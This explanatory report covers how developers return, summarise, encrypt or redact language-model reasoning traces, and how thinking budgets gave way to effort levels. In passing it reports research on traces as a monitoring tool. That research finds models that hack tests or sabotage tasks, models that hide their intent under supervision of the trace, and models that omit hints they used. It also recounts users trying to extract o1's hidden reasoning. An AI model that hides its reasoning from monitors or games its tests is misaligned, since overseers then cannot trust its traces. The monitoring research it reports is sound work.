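# Recording the reasoning of language models, and what encrypted and redacted thinking keeps from outside researchers

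## What a reasoning trace is and what an outsider can hold of it

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model generates before it gives an answer or takes an action. The complete text is called the raw trace, or chain of thought. It can contain false starts, checks, guesses about what the user wants and plans for the next step, and it may be much longer than the answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google withhold the raw trace from users of their Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Users instead get a shortened version, an encrypted copy, or a count of the trace's length. Some other developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, return the whole trace.

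Anyone outside the company that developed a model who wants to know why the model did something has to work from whatever form of its reasoning trace they have. How any of the trace leaves the developer's computers depends on how programs exchange text with models.

### Tokens, requests and reasoning models

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. It generates them one at a time, basing each on everything before it, and developers charge by the token. In an example from Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, the greeting "Hello, Claude" counts as 12 input tokens and the reply "Hello!" as 6 output tokens. These counts are higher than they would be for the words alone, presumably because they include hidden formatting around each message.

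Programmers use a commercial model through an API (application programming interface), a set of rules by which one program sends a request to another and gets a response. The user's program sends text to the developer's server, which runs the model on that text and returns what the model generated, along with the token counts. The "user" here is whoever runs the program, such as a company selling a product or a researcher running a test.

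A reasoning model is a language model that its developer has trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers or acts. Earlier models could do something similar if the user asked them to think aloud. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by how training shapes them. Thinking aloud on request is ordinary output, which training pushes to look helpful and harmless. When developers train a reasoning model by trial and error, they mostly reward the final answer, so the trace changes mainly in ways that help the model reach a rewarded answer. The trace may therefore contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers, including an intention to misbehave.

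### Why reasoning travels to the user and back

A model on its own only produces text. To let it act, the programmer describes tools in the request, such as one that looks up the weather or one that edits a file. The model can then respond with a tool call, a structured line that names a tool and its inputs. The user's program carries out the call and sends the result back. An agent run is one task in which the model repeatedly reasons, calls tools and reads the results.

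DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, a page of the company's documentation, shows a short run in full, including the raw reasoning. The user asks for tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou, and the program offers the model two tools, one for today's date and one for a forecast. The model reasons that it needs the date and calls the date tool, which returns 19 April 2026. It then reasons that tomorrow is 20 April and asks for the forecast for that day. The tool returns cloud and 7 to 13 degrees. The model produces one more line of reasoning and writes its answer. The run takes three requests, each with a separate piece of reasoning.

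Many model APIs are stateless, meaning that the server keeps nothing between those requests and the user's program sends the entire conversation again each time. (Anthropic is testing an exception, in which the server holds a conversation that expires five minutes after the last request.) Google's *Thought signatures* shows how the requests grow, using the example of a user who asks the model to check flight AA100 and, if it is late, to book a taxi for two hours before departure. The first request contains only that instruction and the list of tools. The second repeats all of it and adds the model's call to the flight checker, an encrypted block of reasoning, and the result, which is that the flight is delayed and leaves at 12 PM. The third repeats everything in the second and adds the taxi booking for 10 AM, another encrypted block, and the confirmation.

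Reasoning has to leave the server because a model that calls a tool stops partway through a response and, when the result arrives, continues that response using only what the request contains. If the reasoning is missing, the model has a record of its tool call but not of the call's purpose. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the main documentation page on Claude's reasoning, therefore tells users to return every thinking block (the part of a response that holds reasoning) complete and unmodified alongside the tool result. DeepSeek rejects a request with tools if the earlier reasoning is absent. Xiaomi's *Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn Conversations for Agent Products* sets a similar rule for the company's MiMo models, on the ground that the model's context would otherwise be incomplete. The rules are looser when no tool is involved. DeepSeek's server, for example, ignores old reasoning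 from a conversation without tool calls.

DeepSeek and Xiaomi give the user the reasoning as readable text, and the user sends it back. A developer that wants to hide the reasoning must make it available for later responses without letting the user read it. It can use a stateful API, in which the server stores the reasoning and the user's program sends only a reference number. It can also encrypt the reasoning with a key that only the developer holds, give the encrypted text to the user's program, and decrypt it when the program sends it back. OpenAI offers both options. Its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a tutorial from the time of its o3 and o4-mini models, describes encryption as a service for customers whose rules forbid OpenAI to store their data. The server decrypts the reasoning in memory, uses it for the next response and then discards it.

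The developer Goedecke took a less charitable view of the stateful version in *The whole point of OpenAI's Responses API is to help them hide*. OpenAI promoted it as faster and more capable, but he argued that a server that remembers the conversation has no inherent advantage over a user's program that sends it, as long as the program has the reasoning to send, which OpenAI's users did not. That OpenAI's motive was to hide the reasoning is his inference, but his technical point is sound, because a hidden trace is lost between requests when the interface returns only answers.

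### One arithmetic problem in four forms

Anthropic illustrates Claude's reasoning with the problem of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. The answer is 21. An outsider could have the reasoning behind that answer in any of four forms.

The fullest is the **raw trace**. It is available from developers that return it, or from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Anthropic returns it under no setting, so the following example is invented:

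> Need gcd(1071, 462). Factor them? 462 = 2 × 3 × 7 × 11. 1071 = 3 × 357 = 3 × 3 × 7 × 17. They share a 3 and a 7, so 21. Quick check with Euclid: 1071 − 2 × 462 = 147, then 462 − 3 × 147 = 21, and 147 = 7 × 21. Yes, 21. Euclid is easier to show, so use that in the answer.

A **summary** is shorter and tidier than the reasoning it describes. Anthropic's published summary for this problem names Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor by repeatedly dividing and keeping the remainder, and then lists the divisions: 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, and 147 = 7 × 21. A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. This summary would be accurate for the invented trace above, but it would omit that the model factored the numbers first and picked Euclid's algorithm for presentation. Someone who has only the summary cannot tell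 whether anything like that happened.

Summaries can also read more like a trace than they are. OpenAI's current guide to reasoning models includes an example summary for a question asking for the capital of France. The summary is a full first-person paragraph about keeping the reply brief and perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm, and the answer that follows is six words long.

The third form is an **encrypted copy** of the full reasoning, which the user can store, measure and send back but not read. In Anthropic's example it sits in a field called "signature" and begins `EqQBCgIYAhIM1gbcDa9GJwZA2b`. Many recent Claude models return this copy by default and leave the readable field empty. Google's models work similarly. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, every step of reasoning comes with an encrypted signature, even when the model reasoned very little, but the summary is optional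 and may be blank.

The last kind of record contains only **numbers**. For the divisor problem, it might be one line giving 140 reasoning tokens (an invented figure). When OpenAI had o4-mini tell a joke, 128 of the 148 output tokens were reasoning that the user never saw. Google's published record for a puzzle about which of three people lives in which house lists 297 thought tokens and 171 output tokens. These counts refer to the full trace, because all three companies bill for the full trace whatever they show, so the length of a summary doesn't indicate the size of the bill. OpenAI warns that a user can pay for reasoning and get no answer if the model reaches its token limit before it writes anything visible.

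An outsider can also take their own measurements, such as the length of the encrypted block or the seconds before the answer starts. Time is a rough measure because it also depends on how busy the server is. Even an exact token count gives only the amount of reasoning, so it can't distinguish 140 tokens of factoring from 140 tokens of guessing what the question was for.

A single response often combines these forms. For example, a Claude user with summaries switched on gets the summary and the encrypted copy in the same block, and the token count at the end.

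### Who wants traces, and for what

Programmers want traces for debugging. Google recommends that they read thought summaries to understand failures and improve their prompts, and a summary may well be enough for that. A company whose agent has deleted the wrong files wants something closer to an audit record, showing how the model interpreted its instructions and at which step it went wrong. People who test models for dangerous behaviour need the detail most. Korbak and colleagues note that models that exploit a flaw in a test or sabotage a task have often written this in their traces, in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack". Traces can also expose problems with the test itself, such as a broken tool, an answer the model had memorised, or signs that the model had recognised it was being tested. For researchers who study how models reason, the trace is the object of study, and another model's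 paraphrase is a poor substitute. Evaluators looking for one telling sentence in thousands have a similar concern about paraphrase.

Korbak and colleagues take no position on whether every developer should publish raw traces. Publishing them would let users notice and report problems, but it would also give developers a commercial and legal reason to train the traces to look respectable, which could ruin them as evidence.

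### Faithfulness and monitorability

How good a trace is as evidence is a separate question from who can read it, and depends partly on its faithfulness, the degree to which it states what actually led the model to its answer. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because researchers cannot yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to compare the trace with it.

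Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace can predict or detect some property of the model's behaviour, such as an attempt to deceive the user. It is a more practical standard than faithfulness, and it depends on the reader, who may be a person or another model. A trace can be unfaithful in places and still be monitorable, because a plain statement of intent to cheat is useful to a monitor even if the trace leaves out other parts of the reasoning.

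Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind score two parts of monitorability from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether a person can read and follow the text. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Wrong turns do not lower either score. A trace in a language foreign to the user scores 0 for legibility but can still score 4 for coverage if a translation would reveal every step.

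The divisor problem can also illustrate the opposite case, a trace that is fully legible but has no coverage. Suppose the whole trace reads, "I need the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. I'll work through it carefully, check the result and then answer." The model then answers 21. Every word of the trace is clear, but it includes none of the arithmetic.

A trace that does list the three divisions gets full marks on both scales, but it may still be unfaithful. The model could have recalled the answer, or found it in a file, and written the divisions afterwards. With numbers this small, it doesn't need to write out the work. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity to think out loud from the propensity to do so. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass information through a fixed stack of layers for each token. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one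 only if the model writes it out as a token and reads it in again. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to go through the trace, which serves as working memory. On shorter problems the model may think out loud out of habit, and it could lose that habit. Even on hard problems, only some of the reasoning has to appear in the trace, and the incriminating part might not.

All of this applies to the raw trace, and a summary adds another place where a step can go missing. If a summary doesn't mention a check that the model should have made, the model may have skipped the check or made it without writing it down, or the summariser may have dropped it. An outsider with the raw trace could at least find out whether the summariser dropped it.

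## Hidden, open and partly redacted reasoning: September 2024 to spring 2025

Before September 2024, recording a language model's reasoning took no special effort. Users had found that a model did better on hard questions if they asked it to "think step by step". The model wrote the steps into its answer, so saving the answer also saved the steps. *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) traces this trick to a May 2022 paper, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*.

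Reasoning models write their reasoning separately from their answers, so developers can show or withhold it. In the six months from September 2024, OpenAI withheld it, DeepSeek returned all of it, and Anthropic returned all but the passages its safety systems flagged.

### OpenAI hides o1's reasoning

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported that o1 did better the longer it reasoned. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest mathematics students in American high schools, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. The announcement included o1-preview's chain of thought on several difficult problems, but OpenAI would not show users the raw chains of thought for their own questions.

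The ChatGPT app showed o1 users a model-written summary of the reasoning, but the API returned neither the reasoning nor a summary. Willison, a software developer, noted that OpenAI still charged API users for the hidden reasoning tokens as output, and that it advised setting aside about 25,000 of them for suitable prompts. At launch o1 could not call tools, so OpenAI did not yet need a way to restore the reasoning after a tool call.

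OpenAI gave three reasons for hiding the chain of thought: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring it. It explained only the last. OpenAI argued that if the trace is faithful and legible, the company can use it to "read the mind" of the model and might, for example, look for signs that the model is manipulating the user. This works only if the model can express its thoughts in unaltered form, so OpenAI cannot train the trace to comply with its policies or to please users. Without that training, the trace may contain things that OpenAI does not want users to see, so the company hides it.

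That is a good argument for leaving the trace untrained, but a weaker one for hiding it, since OpenAI can monitor a trace whether or not users can read it. The reason for hiding it is that OpenAI was reluctant to show users "an unaligned chain of thought", which is a concern about its product. Hiding the trace could also help keep it untrained, because a company whose users read the traces has a motive to clean them up, as Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025. OpenAI did not make that connection in 2024, and it described monitoring as something it might want to do in future.

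OpenAI's later research supports the part about training. It found that a second language model could effectively flag misbehaviour by reading the traces of a model in the same class as o1. But it also found that if developers apply strong supervision directly to the trace, a model can learn to hide its intent and keep misbehaving. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. None of these results required hiding the trace from users.

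In the o1 announcement, OpenAI wrote that it could not train policy compliance onto the chain of thought, but it also credited part of o1's safety to "integrating our policies for model behavior into the chain of thought". On a set of harmful prompts that included jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules), GPT-4o gave safe responses 71% of the time and o1-preview 93%. Teaching a model to reason about rules is different from penalising it for a trace that breaks them, but it still affects what the model writes in the trace. OpenAI did not explain how it separated the two.

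OpenAI did not elaborate on competitive advantage and gave no argument about user experience. Willison took competitive advantage to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train their models on reasoning it had paid to develop, a practice known as distillation.

The company acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages, without listing them, and said it tried to compensate by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer. This helps a user who wants a better answer but does little for a programmer trying to find out why an answer is wrong, because the clue may be an idea the model considered and dropped. Willison was "not at all happy" with the decision and called it a big step backwards for people who build on these models.

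### Warnings to users who asked

Users began trying to extract o1's raw reasoning as soon as the model came out, and OpenAI sent some of them warnings. PC Gamer's *'Please halt this activity'* quotes an email that told users to stop and follow OpenAI's terms of use, and warned that they could lose access to "GPT-4o with Reasoning" if they broke the policy again. 80 Level's *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models* says this was OpenAI's internal name for o1. Landymore's *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* reports that the emails told users their requests had been flagged for "attempting to circumvent safeguards" ("Strawberry" was the model's code name).

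Accounts differ on what triggered a warning. One user, thebes, blamed the phrase "reasoning trace", and others said that the word "reasoning" was enough. Marco Figueroa of Mozilla, who had been trying to jailbreak the model, also received the email. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, got a warning inside the chat after telling the model *not* to tell him anything about its reasoning trace. PC Gamer took this as fairly concrete evidence that OpenAI had banned certain phrases regardless of context. The warning does look like it came from an automatic filter, but this is a single case.

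These reports are not independent, since PC Gamer, Landymore and 80 Level all cite the same Ars Technica article. Much of the evidence consists of users' own posts. It is unclear how many people OpenAI warned, and neither PC Gamer nor Landymore names anyone who lost access. Some headlines also overstated the threat in the emails. Business Insider's *Don't ask OpenAI's new model how it 'thinks'* (2024) warned of "a ban", but the quoted threat concerned access to one model.

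Even so, the warnings closed off the obvious workaround of asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer. They also made no visible exception for research. Landymore pointed out that this was a problem for red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, and that it left more of the responsibility for the model's safety with OpenAI alone.

### DeepSeek returns the whole trace

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and published the parameters, so anyone with enough hardware could run the model and read everything it generated. DeepSeek's API also offered a reasoning model, `deepseek-reasoner`, which returned the chain of thought in a field called `reasoning_content` and the answer in `content`. DeepSeek invited users to "view, display, and distill" the reasoning, so it permitted the use that Willison thought OpenAI was trying to prevent.

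In an example conversation in DeepSeek's documentation, the user asks which is greater, 9.11 or 9.8, and then how many Rs there are in "strawberry". Before sending the second question, the program has to delete the reasoning from the first response, because the server rejects any request that contains it. (DeepSeek's later rule for tool use is the reverse, but `deepseek-reasoner` could not call tools under this documentation.) Each request repeats the earlier conversation without the reasoning, so saving only the last request would have preserved the questions and answers but lost all the reasoning. Anyone who wanted the traces had to save each response as it arrived.

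With the raw text available, researchers could experiment on another company's model. That spring, Anthropic's Alignment Science team tested whether reasoning models admit what influences them, using DeepSeek-R1 and its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers added a hint about the answer to a test question and, if the model used the hint, checked whether it mentioned doing so. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor says the answer is A. Others were more troubling, such as a statement that the model has unauthorised access to a system, followed by the correct answer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*, the two reasoning models were more faithful than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, comparable models without reasoning training, but still often failed to mention the hint. Anthropic described the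 results as negative.

The experiment requires the complete trace, because a summariser could drop a mention of the hint. Nobody outside OpenAI could therefore have run it properly on o1.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Anthropic's caveats

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025. Users could turn on an "extended thinking" mode and limit how many tokens the model used for it. Anthropic announced in *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) that it would show this thinking "in raw form", which it expected would make answers easier for users to check and trust. It also mentioned its earlier research, in which contradictions between what a model thought and what it told the user had helped to identify possible deception. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, Anthropic's technical report on the model, added that outside researchers could use the thinking to study why long chains of thought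 improve performance and how faithful they are.

The system card includes a sample trace in which Claude finds the probability of rolling at least one six with three dice. Claude works out the chance of no sixes, 125/216, and subtracts it from 1 to get 91/216, or about 42%. It then repeats the calculation in its answer, so on a problem this easy the user learns almost nothing more from the visible thinking.

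Anthropic warned that the traces might not be faithful, the most important caveat for anyone using them as evidence. Its results so far suggested that models "very often make decisions based on factors that they don't explicitly discuss", so it could not rely on monitoring the thinking of current models to make strong arguments about their safety. It also warned that the thinking might seem detached, or contain wrong and half-formed ideas, because it had not received Anthropic's usual character training. OpenAI had cited a similar lack of training as grounds for hiding o1's reasoning, but Anthropic showed users the rough text.

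Anthropic's remaining caveats concerned security. Attackers might use the visible thinking to devise better jailbreaks, though the system card gave only anecdotal evidence of this. Much more speculatively, a model that learned in training that its thoughts would be shown might start to think less predictably or deliberately hide some of them. Anthropic expected these concerns to grow as models became more capable. It called the visible thinking a "research preview" and said it would reconsider whether to show thinking in later releases. In a footnote, it mentioned a possible compromise, which was to train a model to answer truthfully when asked about its thoughts but not reveal them by default.

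Claude 3.7's thinking was fully visible, but it did not cover every step of an agent run. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model returned thinking before its first tool call, but none after tool results until the user sent a new message. The log of a run with ten tool calls might therefore contain one passage of reasoning at the start, followed only by actions and results. Someone investigating a mistake at the eighth call would have had to infer the reason for it from the initial plan.

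### How redacted thinking worked

Anthropic made one exception to showing the thinking, for passages that its safety systems flagged. The process had four steps:

1. Claude generates its reasoning and a safety system flags some of it. Anthropic gave child safety, cyber attacks and dangerous weapons as examples of the topics.
2. The server encrypts some or all of that thinking block and returns it as a separate block of type `redacted_thinking`. The block has no readable text, only a field called `data` with a string such as `EmwKAhgBEgy3va3p`. In Anthropic's own Claude app, users saw the message "the rest of the thought process is not available for this response".
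3. The user's program stores the block. If Claude has called a tool, the program sends the block back with the result, unmodified and in its original place among the other thinking blocks.
4. The server decrypts the block, and Claude continues with its complete reasoning, including the flagged passage.

The flag therefore hid text from the user that the model could still use. Anthropic explained that potentially harmful content in the thinking could still be important for producing a "perfectly benign" response. For example, to answer a question about which cleaning products are unsafe to mix, a model may have to consider what the mixtures produce. A redacted block on its own is not evidence that the user or the model did anything wrong.

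A log of such a response might contain a readable thinking block, then a redacted block, then the answer. It shows where a safety system intervened, and the length of the encrypted string may roughly indicate how much text is missing. But the log does not reveal the subject of the passage or the reason for the flag, and the user cannot check whether the flag was a false alarm. Anthropic's list of topics was not exhaustive, so even a guess at the subject is uncertain.

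This is a particular problem for safety research because the gaps are more likely to fall in reasoning about dangerous subjects. A study of how Claude 3.7 reasoned about cyber attacks could have lost the passages the researchers most needed, while a study of how it solved algebra problems would probably have lost very little.

A log can also lack redacted blocks because the program that recorded it dropped them. Anthropic warns that this happens silently when a program keeps only blocks of type `thinking`. Mishandling redacted blocks could also cause errors. Programmers working on the code editor Zed found that Claude occasionally rejected their requests, a fault they could not easily reproduce, according to *agent: Fix issue with Anthropic thinking models*, their description of the repair. They used a test string that Anthropic provides to make the model return a redacted block on demand,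 and traced the errors to the way their program handled those blocks.

Neither Anthropic's announcement nor its documentation gives a figure for how often it redacted thinking. The announcement says Anthropic aimed for encryption to happen "rarely" and only where the potential for harm is high, and the documentation says "occasionally". Users could count the redacted blocks in their own logs, but a count from a tax-advice service would be a poor guide to the rate for a security company.

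### Whether later models still return these blocks

Amazon and Anthropic give different impressions of what happened to `redacted_thinking` after Claude 3.7. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells access to Claude and publishes its own documentation. AWS's *Thinking encryption* states that redaction applies specifically to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and that Claude 4 models "do not produce redacted thinking blocks". The likely reason, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), is that with Claude 4 Anthropic began to encrypt the full thinking in the `signature` field of every thinking block and show a summary instead, so flagged passages no longer needed a special block type.

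Two groups of programmers got results consistent with this. The Zed team found that the test string worked on Claude 3.7 but apparently not on Claude Sonnet 4. A code comment in LangChain, a widely used library for building on language models, records a similar problem with Sonnet 4.5. The comment appears in a copy of the code published as Supermodel Tools' *test_redacted_thinking()*. The programmer who wrote it was unsure whether the model had stopped returning redacted blocks or the test string was broken, and either could explain the failures.

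In late November 2026, Anthropic's main page on thinking still said that the API "might return" `redacted_thinking` blocks, without limiting this to particular models. Two details suggest that this text was not simply left over from 2025. The page's table of models no longer lists Claude 3.7, and the passage distinguishes redacted blocks from the empty ones that users get under the newer "omitted" setting, so Anthropic must have revised the passage after Claude 3.7 came out.

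The two companies' statements can both be accurate. AWS describes Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. Anthropic's page also covers the later Claude 5 models, and it describes what the API may send, which could include a type of block that current models rarely or never produce. In October 2025 Anthropic told programmers that Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 behaved differently but that "the API shapes remain exactly the same". Claude 3.7 returned redacted blocks, and Anthropic still expects programs to accept them, but its phrase "might return" does not establish that any model on its current list has ever sent one.

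## Thinking budgets and their replacement by effort levels, 2025 to 2026

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic let users set a thinking budget, a target number of reasoning tokens for each request. Google offered budgets with its Gemini 2.5 models. Most users wanted them to control cost and delay, but researchers could also use them in experiments by giving a model the same question with a small budget and a large one and comparing the results. By late 2026 Anthropic had withdrawn budgets from its newer models, and Google recommended against using them with its newer models. Both companies now offer effort levels, which are coarse settings such as low, medium and high. OpenAI's o-series models already had effort levels in 2025.

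### Budgets that an experimenter can enforce

An open-weight reasoning model separates its reasoning from its answer with a closing marker, which it generates like any other token when it finishes reasoning. Someone who runs the model on their own computers controls the software that adds each token. They can insert the marker early, and the model then answers from whatever it has worked out so far. They can also replace the marker with a word such as "Wait" when it appears, so that the model keeps reasoning.

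Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) called this budget forcing in *s1*. They trained an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba for 26 minutes on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model. In one of their examples, the trained model counts the Rs in "raspberry", gets 2 and tries to stop. The software adds "Wait" instead, and the model rereads the question, counts again and answers 3.

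Budget forcing raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%. The exam has 30 problems, so the model went from 15 correct answers to 17, which is not much evidence that the extra reasoning helped. There is stronger evidence that budget forcing controls the length of the reasoning. It kept the reasoning within the limit in all five test runs, whereas stating the limit in the prompt worked in two of five. The model could not reliably count its own tokens, even after training to do so. Limiting the number of reasoning steps instead led the model to write fewer but longer steps, using about as many tokens as before.

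Larger models also have difficulty keeping to a requested reasoning length. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 reasoned for about 8,000 tokens on AIME problems regardless of the number the prompt requested. Raising the request from 2,000 tokens to 32,000 lengthened its responses by only 5%.

Forcing a model to stop has worked better than forcing it to continue. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the gains levelled off after six extensions and that too many could send the model into repetitive loops. *It's Not That Simple* (2025), a reply to their paper, attributes most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning to the harm done by cutting it short. It also reports that adding "Wait" could raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged.

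*Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) examined seven relatively small open-weight models, each allowed up to 32,000 output tokens per programming task. On several combinations of model and test, more than half of the responses used all their tokens on reasoning and never reached an answer. Repetitive loops appeared in 94% of these failures.

Twist and colleagues then tried to shorten the reasoning in two ways. Telling the models to use at most 8,000 reasoning tokens had little effect on most of them. This instruction worked best on OLMo3-7B, a model from the research institute Ai2, whose share of responses over 8,000 tokens fell from 36% to 22%. Inserting the closing marker at a set point always ended the reasoning, and it raised one model's average accuracy by almost 20 percentage points. No single cut-off suited every model. On hard programming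 problems some models kept improving with larger budgets, but one model did best on average with no reasoning.

An experimenter can also fix the length of the reasoning exactly. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes a method in which the software keeps adding "Wait" until the reasoning reaches the chosen number of tokens, then allows the closing marker. *SubTokenTest* (2026) uses a version that also truncates reasoning that exceeds that number, and records the actual number of reasoning and answer tokens in each run. Other researchers have trained models to follow a requested length. *CtrlCoT* (2026) labels each training trace with its approximate token count, and *BudgetThinker* (2025) uses special control tokens. Both report better control of length, but a trained model can still miss its target, and the training may change how it reasons.

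Reasoning of a fixed length can still vary in wording. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) changed only the attention backend, one component of the software that runs a model, and got different text on 39 to 55% of prompts. To make an experiment repeatable, a researcher therefore has to record the software as well as the budget. Reasoning forced by inserting "Wait" is also partly the experimenter's work, since the model might never have written it otherwise.

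### How a budget works on Claude

A Claude user can only send a number, `budget_tokens`, with the request, and cannot insert or remove the closing marker. Anthropic requires the number to be at least 1,024 and lower than `max_tokens`, the limit on reasoning and answer together. The budget can exceed `max_tokens` in interleaved thinking, a mode in which Claude can also reason between tool calls. This is because the budget then covers all the thinking blocks in a turn, which may take several requests, while `max_tokens` covers only one request.

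The budget is a target, while `max_tokens` is a hard limit. Anthropic's advice on caching suggests why the budget is less strict. Changing the budget mid-conversation prevents the server from reusing its stored copy of earlier messages, because the server writes the budget into the prompt. The budget therefore seems to work at least partly as an instruction to the model, as in the weaker of the two methods that Twist and colleagues tested. However, Anthropic may have trained Claude to follow it better than their models did.

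Anthropic's documentation includes a request to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a budget of 10,000 and a `max_tokens` of 16,000. The question is whether infinitely many prime numbers leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Suppose that Claude reasons for 6,000 tokens and writes an 800-token answer, and that the user has summaries switched on. (These counts, and the length of the summary, are invented.)

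| Quantity | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Target for reasoning (`budget_tokens`) | 10,000 |
| Limit on reasoning and answer together (`max_tokens`) | 16,000 |
| Raw reasoning, which the user never sees (`thinking_tokens`) | 6,000 |
| Summary of the reasoning, which the user sees | 400 |
| Answer, which the user sees | 800 |
| Output that Anthropic bills (`output_tokens`) | 6,800 |

The user pays for the 6,000 tokens of raw reasoning and the answer, but not for the summary or the 4,000 unused tokens of the budget. If Claude had reasoned for 11,000 tokens, it would have exceeded the 10,000-token target but still had 5,000 tokens left for the answer. At 16,000 tokens of reasoning, the response would have ended without an answer.

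The budget and the `thinking_tokens` count both apply to the raw reasoning, so a user who doubles the budget is not requesting a summary twice as long.

### Google's budgets and levels, and OpenAI's effort setting

Google's `thinkingBudget` works much like Anthropic's budget, but users can also set it to 0 to turn reasoning off or to -1 to let the model choose the amount. Google accepts values up to 24,576 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 128 to 32,768 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cannot turn its reasoning off. Google warns that a model may use more or less than its budget, and says that the budget applies to the raw thoughts, not the summaries. Sample outputs in Google's cloud documentation for solving a quadratic equation with a budget of 1,024 show 885 and 908 reasoning tokens. Google counts reasoning separately from the answer, whereas Anthropic's `output_tokens` includes both, so researchers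 must add Google's two counts before comparing the companies' logs.

In November 2025 Google introduced `thinking_level` for Gemini 3. Basu Mallick and Schmid (2025) wrote in *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* that the model treats the levels as "relative guidelines" for its reasoning, not as token guarantees. Google has not withdrawn budgets as firmly as Anthropic has. In mid-2026 Gemini 2.5 models still used them, and Gemini 3 models accepted them for compatibility with older programs, although Google warned that using them with Gemini 3 Pro could cause unexpected performance. Gemini 3 models returned an error if a request contained both a budget and a level.

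The lowest level, `minimal`, does not guarantee that a Gemini model will skip reasoning, and not every model offers this level. In August 2026 Google listed `minimal` for Gemini 3.6 Flash but not for the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose lowest level was `low`.

OpenAI's setting is called `reasoning.effort`. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested the company's o-series models, which could be set to low, medium or high but did not allow reasoning to be turned off. OpenAI has since changed its models several times, and the available levels may differ between them. In August 2026, Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, the documentation of a software library that connects to several companies' models, still called OpenAI's control `reasoning.effort`.

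Libraries like this can make a log misleading, because the setting chosen in the library may differ from the one the model's server receives. Nette offers six levels and converts each to the nearest one the model supports, so with Gemini its three highest settings have the same effect. Another tool may convert the same level names into token budgets, as Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning* describes for some services. A researcher should therefore save the setting that the server received.

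### Anthropic withdraws budgets

Anthropic's effort parameter began as a beta feature on Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, according to LiteLLM's *Anthropic Effort Parameter*. That model takes both an effort level and a thinking budget. With Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic deprecated budgets in favor of adaptive thinking, in which Claude decides on each request whether to reason and for how long. Budgets still worked, but users were told to stop relying on them. From Claude Opus 4.7 on, a request with a budget returns an error with instructions to switch to adaptive thinking and effort.

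Anthropic's and AWS's documentation conflict on whether Claude Mythos Preview accepts budgets. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* and its later list of models both say it does, but in May 2026 AWS said the model rejected them. The two services may have handled requests differently. In late November 2026 Anthropic still listed Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 as models that took budgets and did not support adaptive thinking, so researchers could still run experiments with budgets on Claude, but not on its newest models.

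AWS explains the change by saying that adaptive thinking "reliably drives better performance" than a fixed budget. This is plausible, since a fixed budget encourages the model to reason about trivial requests as well as hard ones. Better performance is a reason to prefer adaptive thinking in a product, where nobody needs the amount of reasoning to stay the same across requests.

Claude's effort levels are `low`, `medium`, `high`, `xhigh` and `max`, although some models lack the upper ones. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks at `low`. At `high`, it reasons on most requests that would benefit, and at `max`, its reasoning has no length limit. Even at `max`, Claude may skip reasoning when a request only returns the result of a tool call, and it tends to reason less per request as a conversation gets longer.

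### What the change does to experiments

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model is more likely to cheat on a programming task when it reasons for longer. With an open-weight model, they can force exactly 2,000 tokens of reasoning in half the runs and 8,000 in the other half. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, they can set the same two numbers as budgets. The actual lengths will vary, but Anthropic says Claude thinks on every request when it has a fixed budget. With Claude Opus 5.5, they can only compare effort levels, such as low and high, and some of the low-effort runs may contain no reasoning.

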